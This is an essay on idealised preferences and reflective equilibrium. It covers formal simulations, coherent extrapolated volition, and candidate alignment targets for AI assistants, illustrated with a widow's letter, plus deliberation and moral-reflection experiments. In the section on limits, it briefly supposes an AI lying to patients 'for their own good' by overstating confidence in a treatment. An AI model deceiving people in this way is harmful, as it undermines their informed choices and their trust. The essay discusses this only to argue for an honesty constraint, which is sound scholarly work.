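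The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about some topic, together with their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments linking them. The person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but she can't accept a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same pool. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, assess how well she is doing:

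- **Account** measures how closely her commitments match what her theory implies. She gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or leaves out, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that she has no view on.
- **Systematicity** rewards a theory that implies a lot from few principles. A theory with one principle scores 1.
- **Faithfulness** measures how much of her starting point survives. She gets a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment she drops or reverses, and none for adding new ones.

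For account and faithfulness, the model divides the total penalty by the number of sentences (not counting negations), squares the result and subtracts it from 1. It then combines the three scores into an overall measure of achievement. In their main examples Beisbart and colleagues used these weights:

Achievement = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Reflection then alternates between two steps. The person picks the theory that gives the highest achievement with her current commitments, then picks the commitments that give the highest achievement with that theory. She breaks ties at random and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process never lowers her achievement and always stops. The best possible result is a full equilibrium, in which no other combination of theory and commitments gives higher achievement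 and the theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else.

A guarantee that reflection stops doesn't guarantee that it has only one place to stop. One of their examples shows this well. It uses seven sentences without any content, so the wording here is invented. There are two rival principles:

- *Family comes first* implies that children should visit their ageing parents, that the family should have a say in whom a son marries, and that parents should not disown a child over a marriage. It also implies that a son may not move abroad without asking.
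- *Adults should run their own lives* implies that parents should not disown a child over a marriage, that a son may move abroad without asking, and that he may leave the family trade. It also implies that the family should not have a say in whom he marries.

Suppose the widow starts with five judgements: she favours visits, the family's say, never disowning a child, the son's freedom to move abroad, and his freedom to leave the trade. These are consistent, but neither principle covers them all. Under the model, she has two equally good full equilibria. In one, she adopts the family principle, decides that her son may not move abroad without asking, and drops her view on the trade. In the other, she adopts the principle of independence, gives up the family's say, and drops her view on visits. In each, she loses two of her five starting judgements, so faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)², or about 0.92.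 The other two measures are both 1, and her achievement is about 0.99 either way.

Which outcome she reaches depends on a random choice between two theories that score equally well at the first step. After that, more reflection changes nothing, because both adjustment rules leave her where she is. A small difference at the start would have prevented the tie. In another example, Beisbart and colleagues reverse one of the five judgements. For the widow, this would mean starting with the view that her son may not move abroad without asking, and her only best outcome would then be the family principle.

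They acknowledge that the model ignores how strongly a person holds each commitment. Real people are seldom as evenly balanced as this widow, so adding strengths would break many ties. Somebody would still have to choose the model's three weights, which set how much faithfulness counts against simplicity. A person who values staying close to her starting point will choose differently from one who values a tidy theory, so choosing the weights raises Carlsmith's problem of choosing a procedure again.

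### How often the model gives one answer

When Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points on the same seven sentences, 95 per cent of runs ended in a state with the highest possible achievement, and three quarters of those were full equilibria. With the four original starting points and randomly varied weights, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. So the process usually reaches the highest possible achievement, but it sometimes stops short of it.

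Later simulations tested convergence directly. They used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences, with two random starting points for each, making 26,000 cases. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The process reached at least one full equilibrium in 13,621 cases and none in the rest, which were nearly half of the total. Of the 13,621 cases, 10,440, or 77 per cent, reached only one full equilibrium. A unique outcome was therefore common for a single reasoner, but far from certain.

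Two reasoners with different starting points agreed much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each reasoner had exactly one full equilibrium, 648 (27 per cent) had the same one. A less demanding test is whether two reasoners could combine their views without contradiction. Among pairs who both reached full equilibrium, reflection increased this compatibility from 7 per cent of starting points to 31 per cent of outcomes.

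A further set of simulations tried all 2,186 possible starting points on each of 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different outcomes. Across all starting points, however, every sentence was accepted in some outcome and rejected in another, and this was true in all 30 sets. Among the outcomes a single reasoner could reach from one starting point, this happened in only 8 of 30,879 runs. This fits Carlsmith's guess about bricks and helium, that a person's possible endpoints may differ without being completely open.

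In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original model with three variants and found that the results depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They concluded that nobody can say in general how well the models perform. Real reflection also involves far more than seven sentences. With a hundred, each of which a person can accept, reject or leave open, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions and many more chances for ties. The 77 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many people have definite values, but the simulations do show that a precise and sensible method of reflection can have several best outcomes for the same person.

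### Ten reasoners who begin alike

Beisbart and colleagues gave their reasoner every sentence at once. Baumgaertner and Lassiter modelled people who consider one case at a time, as philosophers do when somebody thinks of a new thought experiment. In their model, a case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a typical case and a tolerance, the number of features in which another case can differ and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the reasoner should accept or reject them.

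Whenever an intuition conflicts with a reasoner's principle, she has to set the intuition aside, postpone the case, change the typical case or change the tolerance. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made sure that every reasoner would eventually reach an equilibrium, so that they could see how many different equilibria ten reasoners would reach.

When the ten had little in common, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Starting from the same principle helped, but many still drifted apart. They came close to agreement only when they also considered the cases in the same order, had the same habits for resolving conflicts, had the same number of intuitions and ranked the features of cases in the same way. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share so much.

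They also found that more intuitions led to more disagreement, even though intuitions are evidence about what a person cares about. Each intuition can conflict with her principle, and each conflict adds a choice about how to resolve it. Arranging the intuitions around one essential feature reduced disagreement only when there were few intuitions.

These results also bear on a single person, because ten reasoners who start out alike can represent ten attempts by one person to reflect. But two features of the model probably exaggerate the problem. It counts two equilibria as different even if their principles are nearly the same, and it never lets a reasoner reconsider a case she has accepted or rejected. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ruled out reconsideration to guarantee that reflection would finish, but as a result early verdicts permanently constrain later ones, much as in the widow's halving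 steps. A person who could reconsider old cases might drift less, although she might also never finish.

### Whether rational people would agree

Michael Smith expects much more convergence than any of these models produces. He thinks that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter read him as making this a necessary condition for moral realism. If Smith is right about convergence, the problem of multiple endpoints largely disappears, because everyone's reflection would lead to the same outcome.

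*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole* argues that the kind of realism that would matter in practice implies that philosophically sophisticated people would agree after ideal reflection. The paper treats this as a claim that could turn out false, and predicts that they would still disagree, because ideas such as "doing good impartially" can be made precise in several defensible ways. For example, careful people may continue to disagree about population ethics, which deals with how many people there should be and how well off they should be.

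There is some historical evidence for each side. The essay notes that Jeremy Bentham, writing from the late eighteenth century onwards, called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and protection for animals, and privately defended decriminalising homosexual acts. Many later people came to agree with him, as we would expect if careful thought tended towards the same answers. But some of them had read him or been taught by people who had, so they did not all reach these views independently. The essay also notes that the ethical views of people in the effective altruism movement cluster by region and reflect what they happened to read first. Neither observation shows what would happen after unlimited reflection.

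The simulations don't refute Smith either. Their sentences have no content, so nothing in the model could make "relieve pain" a more reasonable commitment than its negation. A fully rational person in Smith's sense would know all the relevant facts and might see reasons that the model leaves out. The simulations do count against the idea that seeking coherence is enough to make people agree. Giving more weight to systematicity, the model's nearest equivalent to the unity Smith requires among a person's desires, made outcomes more compatible but did not produce a single one. If rational people would converge, something in the content of the reasons must lead them to agree. A realist, who believes in independent truths about value, can appeal to that content more easily than an idealising subjectivist can.

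A strict standard gives a complete answer only if reflection has a single outcome, but a single outcome isn't enough to show that the answer is the person's own. Carlsmith imagines an idea so persuasive that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All his idealised selves would then agree, but he might still think that something had gone wrong with all of them.

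Disagreement also doesn't give someone a reason to abandon a value she already holds firmly. The essay argues that a moral conviction matters because of what it is about, such as the people it leads her to help, whether or not every other careful thinker would share it. If moral realism is true, their disagreement may be evidence that she has made a mistake. But if it is false, learning that an equally thoughtful person would reach a different view gives her no reason to care less about the people she helps.

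## Reflective values as a target for AI systems

Someone who builds an AI assistant for the widow can't leave open what she would value after years of thought, as a philosopher can, because the assistant has to respond to her requests. Late one night, she might ask it to help her write a letter to her son to break up his engagement. The assistant could write the letter at once, suggest that she reread the draft in the morning, or tell her that the foreign property law does not exist. It could also predict what she would want after ten years of reflection and act on that, whatever she says that night.

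Preference idealisation means having an AI system serve what its user would want on reflection instead of what she asks for now. This instruction is incomplete until someone specifies how much reflection, and with what information, because a week of calm thought and a century of thought with full information may lead her to want opposite things.

If designers don't specify which of a person's preferences an AI system should follow, the training method will determine it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes work by Carroll and colleagues on AI systems whose users' preferences change over time. Systems that learn from a person's demonstrations favour her earlier preferences, recommender systems favour whatever engages her at the moment, and systems trained on human ratings favour her judgements after the interaction.

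Carroll and colleagues also considered a rule that avoids choosing between these moments. It allows an assistant to act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in the model. Doing nothing always passes this test, so Kanwal and Tran expect the rule would often lead to inaction. An assistant that does more than the rule allows has to give some of the widow's possible selves more authority than others.

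### Coherent extrapolated volition

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the case for idealising with Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A when the diamond is in box B. Box A is his decision, and box B is his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would not help him. The example corrects only one of Fred's beliefs, so it supports a much weaker standard than the proposal it introduces requires.

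*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea to humanity as a whole. It proposed that an AI far more capable than people should act on what humanity would wish under certain conditions. The table breaks down the definition clause by clause.

| Clause | What it adds | Strict, or deferring to the person? |
|---|---|---|
| "if we knew more" | Facts that people lack | Strict |
| "thought faster" | More reasoning than a lifetime allows | Strict |
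| "were more the people we wished we were" | Each person's own ideals of character | Deferring |
| "had grown up farther together" | Longer development in other people's company | Strict about time, but open about direction |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | A limit to conclusions on which reflection settles | Neither, since it restricts what the AI acts on |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | A limit to wishes that fit together | Neither, for the same reason |
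| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | People's own choice of procedure | Deferring |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | People's own reading of the result | Deferring |

The strict and deferring clauses can conflict. Suppose the widow wishes she were a woman who trusts tradition without examining it. Knowing more would make her less like that woman. The definition doesn't specify whether to use her wish from before or after she learns the facts, and the two may differ. The clause about extrapolating as people wish might settle this, but it also brings back the circularity of using a person's attitudes to choose the procedure that tests them.

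Yudkowsky also proposed tracking how far an extrapolation had gone, which he called its distance. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion to her, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. This is close to the range from loose to strict standards. A designer could therefore let an assistant act freely on short extrapolations and require much more caution for long ones, instead of using one standard for everything.

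A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is stricter. It supposes that people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as the AI does and have considered all the arguments. It replaces the wish to be better people with perfect self-knowledge and better self-control or ability to modify oneself. The AI would act only to the extent that most people, idealised in this way, would predictably want the same things. The summary recommends this target only to designers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals, so it is not advice for building an assistant like the widow's.

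### Exact definitions and a menu of targets

In *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano tried to state such a target precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. "Indirect normativity" means specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it. His proposal works roughly like this:

1. Use data about a person to pick out a mathematical model of how she thinks.
2. Define what this model would do in a comfortable simulated setting with practically unlimited computing power, where she could do research and consult copies of herself.
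3. Treat what she finally writes down as a utility function, which is a rule for scoring possible outcomes.
4. Have the AI maximise that function.

The AI would estimate the simulation's result without anyone having to run it, much as a mathematician can form a view about a calculation too long to carry out.

This proposal is extremely strict about time and resources but lets the person decide almost entirely how to use them. If the widow's model spent its first century strengthening her attachment to village custom, the result would still satisfy the definition. An exact definition also does not remove the path dependence found in the models of reflection. A model of the widow as she was one morning might reach a different final answer from a model of her a week later, and the designer would have to pick one.

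Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, gave a broader list of possible targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The table applies his list to the widow's letter.

| What the AI follows | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Write exactly the letter she dictates |
| Expressed intentions | Write the letter she evidently means, and fix a sentence that would defeat her purpose |
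| Revealed preferences | Notice that she has deleted three such letters, and hold this one back |
| Informed preferences | Do what she would want if she were informed and rational |
| Interests or well-being | Protect her relationship with her son, if that is best for her |
| Values | Do what is morally right as she or her society defines it, which may mean leaving the choice to her son |

Only informed preferences count as preference idealisation in the sense used here. The label still covers almost the whole range of standards, since "informed" could mean that the widow has learned one fact about property law or has the complete knowledge of Railton's Lonnie-Plus. But Gabriel's main concern was to find fair principles for AI that people could endorse on reflection, even though their moral beliefs vary widely.

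### Asking the user to reflect

A system can also help a real person reflect instead of predicting what an imaginary one would conclude. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a chat program for this purpose and tested it in two small studies.

In one study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker move around a grid containing rubbish and four orchards, one belonging to the worker and the rest to three others. For each of a few recordings, participants explained in one to three sentences whether the worker had behaved respectfully. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to them and suggested others, such as whether the worker picked up rubbish or took its neighbours' apples. Participants could revise their explanations. They also received a question about a recording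 on which the program's prediction was especially uncertain. The conversation took 16 minutes on average.

Participants then labelled 50 recordings, and Blair and colleagues used 20 of them to test how well the program had learned each person's idea of respect. The program scored 68 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A version that used only the explanations people gave before the program prompted them to reflect scored 59 per cent. Participants mentioned 12 features in total, and only two people relied on exactly the same ones.

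The other study asked nine people whether a self-driving car should swerve in unavoidable accidents. The program scored 65 per cent, against 53 per cent for the version without reflection, though with so few people the size of the gain is very uncertain. Conventional models performed better here. One kind, trained separately for each participant on 30 labelled accidents, averaged 79 per cent. A caption in the same paper nevertheless describes the reflective program as consistently ahead.

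These results are for a very loose standard of reflection. Participants spent about 15 minutes considering a value from their existing point of view, and nobody checked whether false beliefs affected their views. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, because the reflective version had more information about each person.

A more important problem for reflective values is that participants labelled the test recordings after talking to the program, and several said its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Its score therefore partly measures how well it predicted views it had helped to form. The accident study gives some evidence that the conversation also helps people express views they already have, since only one of the nine participants revised their explanations and the program still improved.

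Correcting beliefs would make this method stricter without making it much longer. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, discuss a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that amounts to asking people what they would prefer if a particular belief were false. The assistant could ask the widow, "Would you still oppose the marriage if your son kept his property?" Kazeev and Phan consider this a partial improvement, because a person's beliefs can also distort her answer. The widow may say yes because she cannot take seriously the possibility that her son would keep his property.

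### Endorsement at a chosen time

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how an AI may change its user over time. Their framework assumes that preferences have layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and that using an AI system changes them. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being as far as it can estimate it, but may use only policies that meet several conditions. One of these is reflective endorsement:

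D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events up to a time T, including the AI's actions and the person's changing beliefs and preferences. θ_T is her preferences at T. D measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back, and is high if she would then prefer some change to τ that was readily available. ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. The formula only rules out courses of action that she would later reject. It does not require the AI to maximize her endorsement, which would give it a reason to make her easily pleased.

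Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends on T, though they don't connect this with strict and loose standards. If T is tomorrow morning, the condition is close to calm endorsement, because the widow has slept but still believes in the property law. If T is five years away, she will probably have learned the truth, met her daughter-in-law's family or lost touch with her son, and had time to compare the village custom with other things she cares about. Moving T later therefore usually makes the standard stricter.

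This doesn't always work. Suppose ε is 0.3 and the assistant sends the letter, which ends the engagement. The widow's dissatisfaction is 0.1 the next morning, so the letter passes. After five years it is 0.7, because her son rarely calls, and the letter fails. After twenty years she has grown used to his absence and tells herself that she was right, so her dissatisfaction has fallen to 0.2 and the letter passes again. Moving T from five years to twenty makes the condition easier to meet in this case, because she has had time to adapt to the loss.

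A later time T gives a person an opportunity to reflect but doesn't ensure that she does. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment, which would catch the letter in this example, though the designers would still have to choose the period.

Another of their conditions is that the expected error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences must not increase. This would stop the assistant from encouraging the widow's mistaken belief about property law, but wouldn't require it to correct her. They do allow an AI to reduce such errors where the evidence is reliable, but a strict standard would have to require it.

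They also limit how far and how fast an AI may move someone's preferences away from where they would have gone under a baseline. This limit could block a helpful correction, since learning the truth might change the widow's mind in one evening. Whether it does depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran suggest might be a human tutor in education. If the widow's baseline is an honest friend who would have told her the same thing, the correction causes no change beyond that baseline, so the assistant may make it.

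Their framework is a sketch, and they have not built a system that uses it. They leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, how much to tolerate and which baseline to use. The framework also shares a practical problem with every strict standard. The assistant has to decide about the letter tonight, so it can only forecast the widow's preferences at T. She can check a forecast about tomorrow morning by answering a question at breakfast, but nobody can check one about twenty years from now before the letter has had its effect.

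### Limits that reflection cannot remove

Kazeev and Phan argue for a minimum standard of conduct that even idealised wishes cannot override. They think an AI should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Their main reason is that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward flattery when they rate its answers, so a system trained on those ratings learns to agree with people.

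Kazeev and Phan also consider the opposite danger, that an AI that cares only about outcomes might learn to lie to people for their own good. For example, it might find that exaggerating confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to keep taking it. Coherent extrapolated volition would permit such lies if idealised people endorsed them. Kazeev and Phan rule them out by making honesty a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. The AI may still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor does.

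So the assistant could help the widow write a persuasive letter about village custom, but it could not repeat the story about property law as fact. She would keep her values, including any that a stricter standard might remove, and the assistant would not add to her mistakes. This gives a loose standard some protection against error without making the assistant guess what she would want after years of thought.

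The justification for the constraint is less secure than the constraint itself. Kazeev and Phan say that the minimum standard expresses what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they want, which is an appeal to reflective values. But some people may reflect and want something else. A dying man might decide, calmly and with all the facts, that he wants his assistant to tell him comforting lies when he becomes confused. The constraint forbids those lies even though his reflective values favour them. Kazeev and Phan also argue that accuracy and honesty help with almost any goal, but this man's goal is an exception. The constraint may still be wise, since a system that lies to some users on request is harder for others to trust, but that defence rests on other people's interests rather than on what he values.

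### Whether there is an endpoint to aim at

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They count coherent extrapolated volition as a precursor, but don't assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. They want to align AI with a changing collection of people who pursue many different goals.

They distinguish guidance that a user has consented to from goals that experts impose on her. Some users may want a system that only follows instructions, while others may authorise one to hold them to their longer-term aims. The widow might tell her assistant one afternoon to delay any letter she writes after midnight. The standard is then partly her own choice, and the assistant can apply it without a theory of her final values. This works less well for someone whose calm choice depends on the error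 itself, such as a fanatical user who asks for help in remaining unwavering.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, object to extrapolation more fundamentally. They argue that coherent extrapolated volition treats all moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time or computing power, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They retell a story from Yudkowsky's essay in which religious fundamentalists are about to complete a superintelligent AI and imagine that an atheist had built it instead. Each side considers how it would persuade the other not to bias the machine, and both decide not to impose their morality. Leibo and colleagues doubt that real societies work this way, and think that norms, courts and legislatures hold societies together by managing conflicts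 between people who never come to agree.

Several of the same researchers later named the underlying assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which a geometer can replace without contradiction. In their view some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have, so AI design should start from the question of how people can live together.

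Part of this objection does not apply to coherent extrapolated volition, whose definition restricts the AI to wishes that converge and cohere. This restriction would be unnecessary if all wishes did. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) warns against assuming that the proposal requires everybody to agree on everything. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. The story of the atheist and the fundamentalists can also be read more modestly, as one in which they still disagree about religion and agree only on restraint. Such an agreement is close to the kind of shared rule that Leibo and colleagues favour.

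The 2025 paper also concedes something to the other side by separating disagreements that better information and discussion might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. Correcting errors is worthwhile for the first kind, even if it does not resolve the second. However, the paper also holds that what a community counts as a fact depends on its own norms of evidence. That would make even correction contestable, though there seems to be little room for dispute over whether a particular property law exists.

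The drawback of this reply is that an AI that acts only on what idealised people agree on will have little to do if they agree on little. The simulations of reflective equilibrium suggest that two reasoners often reach different conclusions. An assistant for one person avoids this problem because it needs only that person's reflective values. But the widow's letter also affects her son. Even after all the correction and deliberation a designer could ask for, she may still oppose the marriage and he may still want it. Having more to share wouldn't resolve the conflict, because they disagree about the same wedding. The assistant then needs a rule about whose decision it is, which no standard for idealising either of them provides.

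## Experiments on deliberation, correction and the "true self"

Researchers can improve a person's conditions for reflection a little and see whether her views change, but they can't give her full information or a century to think. Participants in these experiments get between a few extra seconds and a long weekend, and few researchers have followed them for more than a year afterwards. The results are therefore evidence about loose standards, but only about the early stages of the reflection that strict standards require.

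Most of these experiments also measure opinions about policies or facts, which can change while the values behind them stay the same. The widow, for example, could drop her opposition to the marriage after learning about the property law and still care about the same things.

### A weekend with people who disagree

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly and others to discuss it with. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together, usually for a weekend, and then survey them again with a confidential questionnaire. Participants get briefing papers that experts on opposing sides have checked, discuss the arguments in small groups with a neutral moderator, and question panels of experts who disagree with each other. Nobody votes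 or tries to reach a consensus, so participants feel less pressure to go along with the group.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a national Deliberative Poll. The poll brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, while a control group of 844 stayed at home and answered essentially the same questions. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The parties began far apart on 26 of these, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The table gives the average ratings for six of the 26.

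| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before they apply to stay | 3.30, 2.44 | 7.90, 5.32 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 |
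| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10, 7.94 | 3.50, 2.96 |

Republicans changed their views a lot on immigration, and Democrats changed theirs a lot on expensive economic proposals. The two parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, but the gap grew slightly on the Green New Deal. Fishkin and colleagues count 20 proposals as showing significant depolarisation after allowing for changes in the control group.

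Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an article by the project's own team, gives the figure as all 26, which is correct only for people who began at 0 or 10. Someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, so we would expect some of these people to move even without deliberation. But they moved significantly more than people in the control group who started at the same extremes.

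Participants also came to feel warmer toward the other party. Democrats' average warmth rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. Dislike of political opponents is an evaluative attitude, so a shift in it is closer to a change in values than a new opinion about trade would be.

Some of the new opinions look like old values combined with new facts. Democrats could have worried about the national debt, and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different local conditions, without caring any less about the poor. The discussions of immigration may also have changed some participants' values, because many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. This could have given the others new facts, helped them imagine facts they already knew, or led them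 to care about people they had not cared about before. The questionnaire could not distinguish these possibilities.

Information alone does not seem to have the same effect. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier Deliberative Polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This is awkward for strict standards, since most define ideal conditions by what a person knows and imagines, without including whom she talks to.

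Who people deliberate with may also affect how their views change. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people who discuss an issue with others who already agree tend to become more extreme. A Republican who spent the same weekend with twelve other Republicans might have gone home more opposed to refugees. He would have deliberated either way, so we can't say what he would think "after deliberation" without specifying who he deliberates with.

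### Ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed both groups through the 2020 presidential election. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July 2020, participants had moved much of the way back to their starting scores. Some difference from those scores remained, but it seemed to disappear when the researchers compared it with changes in the control group.

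In October 2020 the control group's voting intentions favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, close to the national result, while those of participants favoured him by 28.2 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their own political opinions worth listening to, and had learned more about which party controlled each house of Congress. The effect on voting was concentrated among people whose policy views had been moderate or slightly left of centre from the start.

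According to Persuasion, participants voted "overwhelmingly according to their post-deliberation policy preferences". But those preferences had largely faded by July, and the researchers did not ask the policy questions again in October. The votes are good evidence that the weekend had some lasting effect, but weak evidence that it permanently changed what participants wanted from government.

Fishkin and colleagues do not think the fading matters for public consultation, which aims to learn what people think just after weighing the arguments. Participants later forget some of what they heard and go back to their usual friends and news. A defender of a strict standard could say the same about values, and treat the view a participant held right after deliberating as a better guide to her values than the view she held later.

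A defender of a loose standard could reply that she was probably calm on some day in July too, and that a view she could hold only in a Dallas hotel was never very much hers. Which side is right depends on why she changed back. The Sunday view has the better claim to be her real one if she forgot the arguments, but the July view does if she went home, heard a good objection that nobody had raised in Dallas and changed her mind again. The surveys recorded what people thought but not why they had returned to their earlier views.

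### A few minutes to think

Loose standards often require much less than a weekend of reflection. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) tested whether even two minutes could help. They gave people a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, followed by an argument that the siblings did nothing wrong. Some people read a strong argument that disgust at incest evolved to prevent unhealthy children and so is no guide to a case with reliable contraception. Others read a weak argument that incest increases love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive only among people who had to wait two minutes before answering.

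This result would support trusting reflection, since the extra time seemed to make people more responsive to good reasons and not just more lenient, but it has not replicated. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares its main title with the original article, describes two preregistered replications with 347 and 717 Czech students, both considerably larger samples than the original. Two minutes of reflection did not increase the advantage of the strong argument in either study. In the larger study, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive whether or not people had time to think.

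The other experiment in the 2012 article used three puzzles with tempting wrong answers to make people more reflective. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball (five cents, not ten). Either before or after the puzzles, people rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to kill one person to save several others. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, gives the original averages as 3.77 for people who did the puzzles first and 3.25 for people who did them afterwards, a moderate difference that only just reached significance.

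Two later attempts that Pereira describes found no significant difference, and in one of them the people who did the puzzles first were slightly less willing to accept the killing. A third attempt, by Paxton and colleagues in 2014, succeeded with a different dilemma, but the statistic Pereira reports for it implies that it compared only 17 people. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts and counts both as failures.

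Experiments that hurry people give similar results. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compared 543 people who answered moral dilemmas under time pressure with 559 who had to wait before answering. The hurried group chose the welfare-maximising option in 48.6 per cent of dilemmas and the delayed group in 45.3 per cent, not a significant difference.

*The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* is especially relevant because it measured people's stated moral values as well as their judgements of particular cases. Hurried participants took an average of 7 seconds on the shorter questions and 21 on the longer ones, while the others took 17 and 49. The two groups' stated values were almost identical. The estimate is precise enough to make a large effect of the extra seconds unlikely, but half a minute is very little time to reconsider a value.

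Asking people for reasons may affect their moral judgments more than giving them time to think. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. Paxton and colleagues had expected reflection to make people attend more to consequences, so it is unclear even which way reflection shifts moral judgments.

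If these results are typical, a person who thinks about a value for two minutes will usually still hold it afterwards. A loose standard that required only that much reflection would rarely exclude any value, and passing it would be little evidence that the value was really hers.

### A class on eating meat

In a study closer to ordinary moral education, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at a Californian university to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

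The researchers also had campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, so they did not have to rely on self-reports. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The students did not know that anyone would connect the class with their lunches, so the change is harder to explain as an attempt to please a teacher.

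In a follow-up with 730 students, the same researchers tested whether vivid images add to the effect of an argument. All the students read and discussed a case for vegetarianism, and half also watched footage of factory farms. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film had no detectable effect on this increase. Meat purchases fell again, perhaps by more among students who saw the film. The film's lack of detectable effect on moral opinions counts slightly against Brandt's emphasis on vividness, though one short film is a limited test.

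These studies come closer than the others to measuring a change in moral values, because students said what they thought was wrong and then behaved somewhat differently. But many of the students may have already cared about animal suffering and only learned how farms cause it, or noticed that their lunch contributed to it. Michael Smith's coherence condition would describe the change in students who noticed this about their lunch well.

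One class can also have lasting effects. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave students a 50-minute talk on meat, climate change and health. In a 2023 article, they reported that these students' meat consumption was 5.6 percentage points lower than a control group's, with no sign of a reversal over three years. Students decide every day whether to eat meat, which may help the effect last, whereas few participants in America in One Room had any occasion to act on their new views about refugees.

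### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

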